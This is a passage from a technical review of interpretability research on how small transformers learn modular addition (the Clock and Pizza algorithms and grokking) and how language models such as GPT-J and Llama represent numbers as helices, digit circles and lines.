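Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network by tracking two quantities. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the Clock circuit forms. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums with those five frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

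Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training sums, and the key frequencies played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although accuracy on unseen sums hardly moved. The network was gradually building the general circuit alongside its memorized answers. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the memorized part disappeared.

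Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights. Once the network gets the training sums right, weight decay favours the general circuit because it needs smaller weights than memorizing does. Less weight decay made grokking take much longer, and without regularization the networks did not grok. With enough training data, the gap between training and test performance vanished. Barez and colleagues describe later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorizing and a generalizing circuit. This account correctly predicted two further effects. In ungrokking, a network loses its general solution when training continues on too little data. In semi-grokking, late generalization is only partial.

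*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows grokking in a simpler network that has no attention and adds modulo 23. During memorization, the network's accuracy on unseen sums fell from 5% to 0%. It first learned pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders, such as 3+8 and 8+3, and suppressed the right answers to pairs that appeared in only one order, which it memorized later. The paper divides generalization into two stages. In the first, the weights still grow while weight decay removes stray frequencies from each neuron. In the second, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominates. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, the weights were already shrinking while the circuit formed. Weight decay plays a role in both accounts, but the exact timing may depend on the network.

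### Averaging points: the Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained similar transformers to add modulo 59, and in some of them fixed the attention weights so that the heads always gave a and b equal weight. Attention could then not multiply, but the networks still learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. Their MLPs had to work from the average of the two points.

Two standard identities show where this average lies:

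(cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

(sin wa + sin wb)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2)

The average therefore lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a+b)/2, half the angle of the sum. Its distance from the centre is the absolute value of cos(w(a−b)/2), which depends on how far apart the operands are.

For 5+4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the average is at 231.4° and 0.90 from the centre. For 2+0, which has the same answer, it is in the opposite direction, at 51.4° and 0.62 from the centre. The averages for all pairs with the answer 2 lie on the line through these two points. Zhong and colleagues compare the region around such a line to two opposite slices of a pizza, which gives the Pizza algorithm its name.

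To find the answer, the network has to treat opposite slices alike. Doubling the angle does this, since 231.4° and 51.4° both become 102.9°, the position of 2. Absolute values can double an angle approximately:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at multiples of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. An MLP can easily produce absolute values, because its neurons replace negative inputs with zero: |x| is the output for x plus the output for −x. The resulting logit is

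|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's logit with an extra factor, which makes the algorithm weak when the operands are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the average doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but modulo 59 the factor for the worst pairs is only 0.027. Using several frequencies helps, because operands that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

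### Telling the two algorithms apart

Because of the Pizza's extra factor, the logit of the right answer should depend on the difference a−b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with "distance irrelevance", the spread of the right answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. A low value suggests that the network uses the Pizza algorithm.

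They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in each operand's vector. The Pizza only uses the sum of the two vectors, so it responds identically to both. The Clock multiplies them, so its response to a change in a depends on b. For two typical networks, the tests gave:

| Test | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the responses to the two operands | 99.4% | 33.4% |
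| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues reduced the first network's number vectors to a single circle, its accuracy dropped to zero for certain values of a−b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

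The algorithm a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a higher share, so more of them learned the Pizza, and one very wide network learned it even with fully ordinary attention. A network that ended up with the Clock showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training.

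The networks don't always arrange numbers on a circle. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had cleanly circular number vectors, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these solutions largely unexplained.

### How neurons double an angle

The formula with two absolute values shows that doubling an angle is possible, but real networks use many neurons and a more complicated combination. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained what these neurons do together. They studied transformers with constant attention that add modulo 59, and found that nearly every neuron has one main frequency and a fixed offset φ. The neuron's activation follows

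ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ))

where ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero. Its effect on the logit of the answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ), so the output offset is twice the input offset. Each neuron's contribution is the product of the two, and the MLP adds these products over neurons with many different offsets.

Such a sum approximates the area under a curve. Plot the product against φ, and each neuron contributes a rectangle whose height is the product at its own offset and whose width is set by the neuron's weights. With enough neurons at well-spread offsets, the rectangles nearly fill the area, which calculus gives exactly:

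∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the logit the algorithm needs, and it no longer contains the halved angle. The extra Pizza factor is the same for every neuron at a given frequency, so it multiplies the whole sum.

In the main network that Yip and colleagues examined, the actual sums differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%. They also used the weights to prove an upper limit on the error without running the network on every addition problem, but this limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%. The offsets do not have to be evenly spaced, and the gaps between neighbouring offsets varied about as much as if the offsets were random. Of 151 networks with different random starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In those 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the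 frequencies.

The doubling comes from the absolute-value part of ReLU. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the part from x adds up to zero over all the offsets. He et al. tested this in their trained modulo-23 network, which has no attention. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value or with squaring, without further training, the network still got every sum right. When they replaced it with plain x, accuracy fell to 4%, about the level of guessing.

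Yip and colleagues also found that their networks avoid much of the Pizza's weakness. The Clock formula fitted the complete logits better than the Pizza formula did, with R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 against 0.86, although attention was constant and could not multiply. The cause is a weaker second frequency in most neurons, usually twice the main one. Numbers that are opposite on one circle coincide on a circle with double the frequency, so the second frequency is strong exactly where the first is weak. It adds a term proportional to

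−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c))

and for opposite operands cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so the term supports the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues had already seen these double-frequency circles, which they called accompanying pizzas, but removing them from the finished network reduced accuracy only to 99.7%. Removing one earlier in training hurt performance more. Zhong and colleagues suggest that weight decay later prunes the circles. This may explain why their results differ from those of Yip and colleagues, who used far weaker weight decay. In either case, the logits alone don't reliably show how a network adds.

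### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention are versions of one procedure. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The answer is unique because 7 and 13 have no common factor and 7 × 13 is 91.

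A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be split in this way. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use a looser substitute for remainders. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, and each neuron is active for a group of neighbours in that order, which they call an approximate coset. For 5+4 modulo 7, neurons centred on the right answer, 2, might cover 1, 2 and 3 at the first frequency, 5, 2 and 6 at the second, and 4, 2 and 0 at the third. Only 2 is in all three groups, which contain the answers with positive scores in the table above.

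Their theory also explains why a few frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random for a modulus n, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a share δ of the highest possible logit, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With a modulus of 113, four random frequencies give at least an even chance of a 10% lead. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found the same logarithmic growth in trained Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention, for both prime and composite moduli. When the modulus was 66, which is composite, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact remainders.

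Networks without attention learn all n/2 frequencies if they have one layer and their inputs are fixed codes for the numbers, but only a handful if they have more layers or can adjust the number vectors. McCracken and colleagues do not know why, or how many neurons each frequency needs. In transformers with several layers, the neurons after the first layer do not fit the simplest formula in their theory, so the researchers used one that allows a mixture of simple waves and waves in a+b.

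*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a geometric version of the same idea. If a is a point on one circle and b is a point on another, the pair is a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and addition maps the torus onto a single circle. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza compute the same map in different ways.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Both use overlapping groups to narrow down the answer in the same way, but the Clock multiplies while the Pizza averages, and only the Pizza has trouble when the operands are on opposite sides of the circle. Experiments show this difference, so the unifying theory gives a more general description, but the distinction between the two is still correct.

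### Why training finds waves

Waves can solve modular addition, and Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, use the training data to derive why training finds them. If the first operand is fixed at 3, the answer is always the second operand shifted three places around the circle of numbers. The data therefore consists of shifts, and waves are the patterns that a shift leaves unchanged except for their starting point. As a result, each frequency in a neuron grows almost independently of the others early in training.

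He and colleagues describe the resulting competition as a lottery. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. The frequency that starts with a large size and an output offset close to twice its input offset grows increasingly fast until it dominates the neuron. Different neurons end up dominated by different frequencies. He and colleagues calculate the exact logits for an idealized network in which all frequencies occur equally often, their offsets balance, and the neurons square their inputs. The right answer gets the highest score, but the Pizza's extra factor, here squared, leaves two smaller false peaks at 2a and 2b, which are 3 and 1 for 5+4 modulo 7.

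Wang and colleagues add that weight decay sets a threshold, so most neurons shrink towards zero and the few that grow are dominated by one frequency. They tested different amounts of weight decay on training sums, a tenth of which had random wrong answers. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and failed on unseen sums. With a moderate amount, it generalized but still memorized the wrong answers. With five times as much, it learned only the rule and did not memorize the wrong answers. When that amount was doubled, it did not learn at all. These theories cover two-layer networks early in training and from small starting weights, so they only suggest what happens in transformers.

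### Adding numbers that variables stand for

In all these experiments, the operands appear directly in the input. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) tested whether a network reuses its addition circuit when it must first look up the operands. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?", with 12 variables and addition modulo 59. They kept about 30% of the number pairs out of training in every form, so if 1+3 was missing, so was c+3 with c=1. Some variables also never appeared in certain positions in the sum.

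The network reached over 98% accuracy on new sequences, whether the sum contained zero, one or two variables. It scored 99.4% on held-out number pairs and 99.6% on variables in new positions.

Two attention layers look up the numbers to add. In the first, each assigned number picks up information about the variable in front of it, and the final "=" picks up the two operands of the sum. If an operand is a variable, the second layer directs "=" to the number with the matching variable. Whether the operands are numbers or variables, the second layer then copies the two numbers' vectors, adds them and passes the result to the only MLP. Exoo and colleagues ran these last steps alone on every pair of numbers and got the right answer for 99.94% of them. The vector entering the MLP was nearly the same for "3+4" as for two variables that stood for 3 and 4.

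The inputs to the MLP's neurons closely follow sums of two waves, one in each operand, as in the other small networks. The MLP receives a plain sum of the two vectors, which matches the Pizza's first step better than the Clock's. The network could add plain numbers almost perfectly while still learning to look up variables, and it handled some of the harder new combinations only in the last phase of training. Exoo and colleagues analysed the mechanism in only one training run, but they expect it to hold for others.

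## How do language models represent numbers?

Language models represent a number's rough size in something like a line, but they also represent numbers on circles, and researchers disagree about which of the two matters more. Small networks that learn modular addition use circles because their task is circular, with 0 coming after 112. Language models learn about numbers from ordinary text, where 36 may be an age, a price or a page, and numbers don't wrap around, so a line would seem to be enough.

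### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and collected the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform of these vectors had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, which other researchers had already seen in a GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on addition. For the numbers 0 to 99, the direction along which the vectors varied most was also close to a straight line in the number. To account for both patterns, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the vector for a number a is

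h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values, and the matrix C gives each value its own direction in the residual stream. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, the shape of a coil spring. This representation combines one line with four circles, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix.

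For the number 36, the nine values are:

| Part | Values for 36 | What they encode |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | size |
| Circle of period 2 | (1, 0), at 0° | even |
| Circle of period 5 | (0.31, 0.95), at 72° | remainder 1 after division by 5 |
| Circle of period 10 | (−0.81, −0.59), at 216° | last digit 6 |
| Circle of period 100 | (−0.64, 0.77), at 129.6° | position between 0 and 99 |

The circles encode overlapping information. For example, the circles of period 2 and 5 together determine the last digit, since 6 is the only digit that is even and leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. The circle of period 100 clearly separates 36 from 86, which lies opposite, but 36 and 37 are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle of period 10.

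Kantamneni and Tegmark used some judgement in choosing the periods. The spike at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. They included period 100 partly because it was strong in the Fourier transform and partly because people count in tens. They regard the Fourier analysis as preliminary and base their conclusions on experiments that change the model's activations.

To fit the helix, they took the vectors at the first operand's position in sums a+b, with a from 0 to 99. At each layer they used principal component analysis to reduce these vectors to 100 dimensions. They then used linear regression to find the coefficients that best predict the reduced vectors from the nine values of B(a), and mapped those coefficients back to the original dimensions to get C.

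### Does the model use the helix?

A good fit would show that the helix is there but not that GPT-J uses it, so Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fit into the model. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first operand and replaced the vector at that operand with the helix fit for a. If the helix keeps everything the model needs, this should raise the logit of the correct answer to a+b as much as patching in the real vector for a does.

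They compared the helix with three other approximations: the first nine directions from PCA, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial with terms a, a², ..., a⁹. They also tested GPT-J on five other tasks. The last column of the table gives the rise in the right answer's logit when they patched in the real vector. The other columns give the share of that rise each approximation restored. Every figure is for the best layer.

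| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial | Rise with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% | 0.98 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% | 6.70 |

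The helix does better than PCA for addition because it keeps more of the variation that addition depends on. PCA keeps more variation between vectors overall, as much as any nine directions can. The circles alone restore 82%, so the line contributes little here.

The helix does worse than PCA on three tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. For division, the polynomial does just as well as the helix although it has no circles. The margin on the last task is small, but the helix restores only about two thirds of the real vector's effect, even though the solution to x − 36 = 0 is just 36. GPT-J's vector for 36 must therefore contain something useful about the number that the helix leaves out. The row for a mod 2 is hard to interpret because all the effects are small and some fits have a larger effect than the real vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J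 uses the helix for addition and may use additional structure for other tasks.

Several controls support the result for addition. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA when used to patch in the other 20%. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just anything. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. A circle of period 100, fitted only to numbers that do not end in 3, placed 3, 13, 23 and so on roughly where they should be, with 93 between 89 and 95. The patching results were similar in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

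The helix describes only the numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, values along the main direction of variation jump at 100, which suggests that three-digit numbers are laid out differently.

### One circle for each digit

The helix represents 36 as a single number with several periodic properties. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models have a separate circle for each decimal digit. They started from the mistakes that models make, such as answering 823 or 633 when the sum 132+238+324+139 is 833. Each of these answers has only one wrong digit. If a model kept the total as a point on a line, noise would push it to a nearby value, and a typical wrong answer would be 831 or 834.

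When Llama 3 8B adds incorrectly, it usually gets a single digit wrong. Levy and Geva gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. GPT-4o's wrong answers on sums of 15 numbers were also mostly off by multiples of 10. GPT-J makes similar errors even when adding two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

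Levy and Geva also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers is larger, using pairs below 1,000 that differ in exactly one digit. If the model represented numbers as points on a line, 121 and 171 should be easier to tell apart than 121 and 122. The model was right 94% of the time when the ones digit differed, 97% when the tens digit differed and 92% when the hundreds digit differed, although those last pairs were at least 100 apart.

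Levy and Geva trained circular probes to look for the digits inside the model. A circular probe is a linear map from a model's vector to two values, which should match the cosine and sine of the digit's angle. The ten digits are spaced 36° apart on a circle, so for the number 36, the probes should give 108° for the tens digit and 216° for the ones digit. Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the remaining 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right.

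The probes scored 91% for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for the digits of the same numbers in other bases scored lower, with 67% and 72% in base 5 and at most 16% in any other base. Having fewer digits cannot explain why base 10 did best, because numbers up to 2,000 also have at most four digits in base 11, where the probes scored 8% and 12%. Probes that treated the whole number as a point on one large circle almost always failed. Circles for digits are not surprising in Mistral, which reads one digit per token, but Llama 3 also has them even though it reads "375" as one token.

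Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama 3 uses these circles. For a prompt such as "375+0=", they reversed the layer 3 vector along the two directions of one digit's probe. This moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 to it modulo 10, so changing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit. In roughly half, the answer was less than one unit of that digit away from the intended number (less than 10 away for the tens digit). Pushing the vector along a line towards a chosen number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also represents the number in another form, or that some of the information had already moved elsewhere before layer 3. Levy and Geva also allow for several redundant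 representations.

The digit circles and the helix are similar. Both have a circle of period 10 for the ones digit, but they represent the tens differently. A digit circle puts all the numbers from 30 to 39 at 108°, while the helix's circle of period 100 moves steadily from 108° at 30 to 140.4° at 39. Levy and Geva's probes could succeed on either, because a probe that turns the circle of period 100 back by 16.2° puts all the thirties within 16.2° of 108°, close enough to round to the digit 3. Reversing the vector turns 36 into 86 on both the tens-digit circle and the circle of period 100. Errors of 10 also fit both accounts, because 26, 36 and 46 coincide on the helix's three circles of shorter period.

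### Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

Fu and colleagues found the spikes in transformers, in language models with other designs, such as Mamba, and in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. A count of how often each number appears in the training text has the spikes too, so they presumably arise because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than nearby numbers.

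Fu and colleagues proved that a linear probe can find the last digit better than by guessing only if the vectors have some strength at period 10 or the shorter periods that divide it evenly. If they have none, the average vector is the same for every last digit. But such a spike, however strong, doesn't guarantee that a probe will work, because there are vectors with the same strength at these periods on which no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing.

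Their proof uses an example in which each number n gets a single value:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

Suppose a model represents each number as a single value, A times the last digit plus B times the number of complete tens. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, 36 gets the value 30.09. Every number below 1,000 that ends in 6 lies between 30 and 33, and every number that ends in 7 lies between 35 and 38, so a linear probe reads the last digit easily. With A = 5 and B = 31, 36 gets the value 123, and the nearest numbers on either side are 35 at 118 and 40 at 124. Numbers with different last digits are mixed along the whole line, and the best linear probe is right only about 11% of the time. The strength at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on A.

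Something similar happens in trained networks, such as the LSTM that had a large spike but an unreadable last digit. On the same probe scale, the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens scored 96 for odd versus even and 85 for the last digit. Gated DeltaNet, a newer kind of recurrent network, scored 95 and 78. The LSTM scored 85 and 39 after Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which pass each layer's input on alongside its output. Word2vec, another method with fixed word vectors, scored 29 for the last digit.

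To find out what in the text makes the last digit readable, they retrained the transformer on altered data:

| Change to the training data | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| Only 8 numbers at a time can influence one another | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only 2 numbers at a time can influence one another | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
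| No number can influence another | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The spikes remained after all these changes, including the last, so how often each number occurs is enough to produce a spike. A readable last digit depends on the words around a number, the other numbers nearby and the length of the context, which the changes remove piece by piece. None of these accounts for the whole score on its own.

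When a network learns from arithmetic alone, the numeral system determines which remainders probes can read from it. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on additions written in different bases. In base 10, probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15, remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, probes did no better than chance and the spikes fell at arbitrary places. They explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A remainder modulo 10 splits into remainders modulo 2 and 5, and a remainder modulo 15 into remainders modulo 3 and 5, but 16 is not a product of two smaller numbers without a common factor.

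Tokenization also affects how models represent numbers. With three digits per token, each output token for a long sum is the sum of two input tokens plus any carry, modulo 1,000, so the network must do modular arithmetic at every step. In transformers trained on nine-digit addition, probes could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every operand and answer fitted into one token, the probes stayed near chance, and the result varied with the optimizer and the random starting point.

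In published language models, the remainders that match base 10 are readable at every size that Fu and colleagues tested. Other remainders appear mainly in larger or newer models:

| Model | Mod 2 | Mod 5 | Mod 10 | Mod 3 | Mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
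| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports that the wave patterns are similar enough across model families that their number vectors are broadly interchangeable. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) attribute a large share of models' errors in elementary arithmetic to imprecise number vectors. They reduced these errors by moving the vectors closer to the ideal pattern.

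### Is size stored on a line?

The main rival view is that models represent a number's value along a single direction. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each operand, and the predictions correlated strongly with the true values from the first layer onwards. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer did no better.

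But the probes were imprecise. At every layer, fewer than half the predictions came within 1% of the true number. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions for numbers of equal length were nearly the same, so the model seems to start from a number's length and refine the estimate later. To test whether the direction affects the model's answers, Zhu and colleagues shifted Mistral's vectors along it while the model answered four-digit sums. At the best layers, the answer became larger in 73% of cases, a loose criterion because any increase counted as a success.

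Another of their experiments fits the digit account better. For 5678+1234, they replaced the vector at the token "7" with the vector at the third 9 in 9999+1234. A linear probe at that position gives the value of the digits so far, 567 in the original sum and 999 in the other. If Mistral used this running value, the answer would have changed by thousands. Instead, it changed from 6912 to 6932, as if only the 7 had become a 9.

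A line has to be precise to support exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. They then added pairs of numbers by adding their points on the line and taking the nearest answer. For answers up to 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Levy and Geva make the same argument for digits. An error of 1% turns 120 into 121 on a line but is too small to move any digit on a circle to its neighbour.

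The line may not be evenly spaced. In the study of Weber's law, Cacioli measured the distances between the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The distances matched differences between the numbers' logarithms far better than differences between the numbers themselves, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. At the best layers for Llama, the logarithmic difference explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while the plain difference explained 14% to 32%. Cacioli argues that this fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

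The study is weak evidence against circles because 16 of its 26 numbers end in 0, so a circle for the last digit would hardly show up. Its check on digit structure tested the number of digits, which explained 8% to 15% of the variation, but not which digits they were.

The accuracy of probes for size can also depend on the kind of text. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a linear probe on Mistral 7B predicted the logarithm of numbers in decimal and scientific notation with an R² above 0.998. On numbers from scientific papers, the R² fell to 0.51. The paper attributes the higher R² to overfitting to narrow prompt formats.

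Still, models use linear information when a task calls for rough size or order. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2025) reports that three language models compare numerical properties of things in linear subspaces, and that changing the vectors there changes the model's choice. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* that Qwen2.5-7B uses a single direction for each number when it compares two, even though its number vectors lie on a curve. The line and the circles can coexist because they lie in different directions. In a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics, the direction for size and the direction for odd and even are 88.8° apart, almost a right angle, according to Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) in *The Representational Geometry of Number*. Which one matters depends on the task, as the table of six tasks suggested for GPT-J.

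### The same number in different coordinates

The representation of 36 may change with the context, although all these accounts are based on the assumption that it stays the same. Hu and colleagues collected vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 from sentences about counting, comparing, adding and other tasks. The directions in which the vectors varied typically overlapped by less than 20% between tasks, but the relative positions of the numbers were much the same. When the researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled one task's vectors to match another's, the remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 or more when they shuffled the numbers.

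Similar positions do not show that the model uses the numbers in the same way. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Readout* by intervening in Gemma 4 12B as it added or subtracted numbers given as text or in a picture, with answers from 0 to 99. For each combination of operation and format, they searched the residual stream just before the answer for 22 directions that control the answer. Swapping the values along these directions between two runs swapped the answers in 69% to 86% of cases.

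Directions learned from text worked poorly on images, and vice versa. For the same operation, they recovered on average 53.2% of the effect of directions learned from the matching input type. Rotating one set to match the other raised this to 71.8%, and both rotating and rescaling raised it to 91.4%. Rescaling alone recovered almost nothing. Gemma therefore arranges answers from text and images in nearly the same pattern but along different directions, and the steps between numbers are about a third smaller for images.

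The pattern also represents the whole answer, not just the next digit, before the model starts writing it. Gemma writes 52 as "5" and then "2". Nine of the directions affect which digit it writes next, and the other 13 have no effect on the digit scores that the final matrix produces. When Juan and colleagues changed the number from 52 to 57 in only those 13 directions, the model still wrote "5", and in 77.6% of such cases "7" became its top choice for the second digit. Results were broadly similar in Ministral 3 14B, a model from another developer.

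Circles seem to matter less in Gemma than in Llama. Juan and colleagues ranked the controlling directions by how closely they matched Fourier features. The 11 closest directions recovered 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B and 23% in Gemma, although a circle of period 10 was clearly visible in Gemma's late layers. Moving the vector along the Fourier features made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of cases in Llama. In Gemma, it did so in about 5% of cases, no better than chance. Llama writes a two-digit answer as one token and Gemma as two, which may be part of the reason, but the models differ in many other ways.

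## Do GPT-J, Pythia and Llama add by rotating numbers?

GPT-J uses the circles in its number vectors when it adds, but it still has to combine the circles for 36 and 59 into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B do this with the Clock algorithm, which adds the numbers' angles. There is good evidence for how the numbers move through the models and how the models represent the sum, but much weaker evidence for how they combine the two numbers.

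### The route from the operands to the answer

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced the route in GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic. They asked questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", covering all four operations in six wordings each. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the operands. They patched the output of each MLP and attention layer at each position, one at a time, from the first prompt into the second and calculated the indirect effect:

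IE = ½ × [(P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′)]

Here r and r′ are the answers to the first and second prompts, and P and P\* are the model's probabilities before and after the replacement. Suppose the replacement raises the probability of r from 1% to 4% and lowers that of r′ from 60% to 30%. The two terms are 3 and 1, and the indirect effect is 2.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, the effect was large in three places: the first MLP at the operand positions, attention layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last position. This suggests that attention carries the operands to the last position, where the later MLPs compute the answer.

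To check this, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of prompts with different operands but the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Components that carry the operands should still have an effect on these pairs, while components that carry the answer should have almost none. The attention layers had much the same pattern of effects as before, but the effect of the late MLPs fell sharply. The table gives the share of the effect of all MLPs that came from those in the second half of the model at the last position. The shares use log(IE + 1) to keep a few very large effects from dominating.

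| Model | Share of late MLPs, different answers | Share of late MLPs, same answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| Goat | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |

For the LLaMA and Goat figures, Stolfo and colleagues used only questions with one-digit answers, because those models' tokenizer splits numbers into digits.

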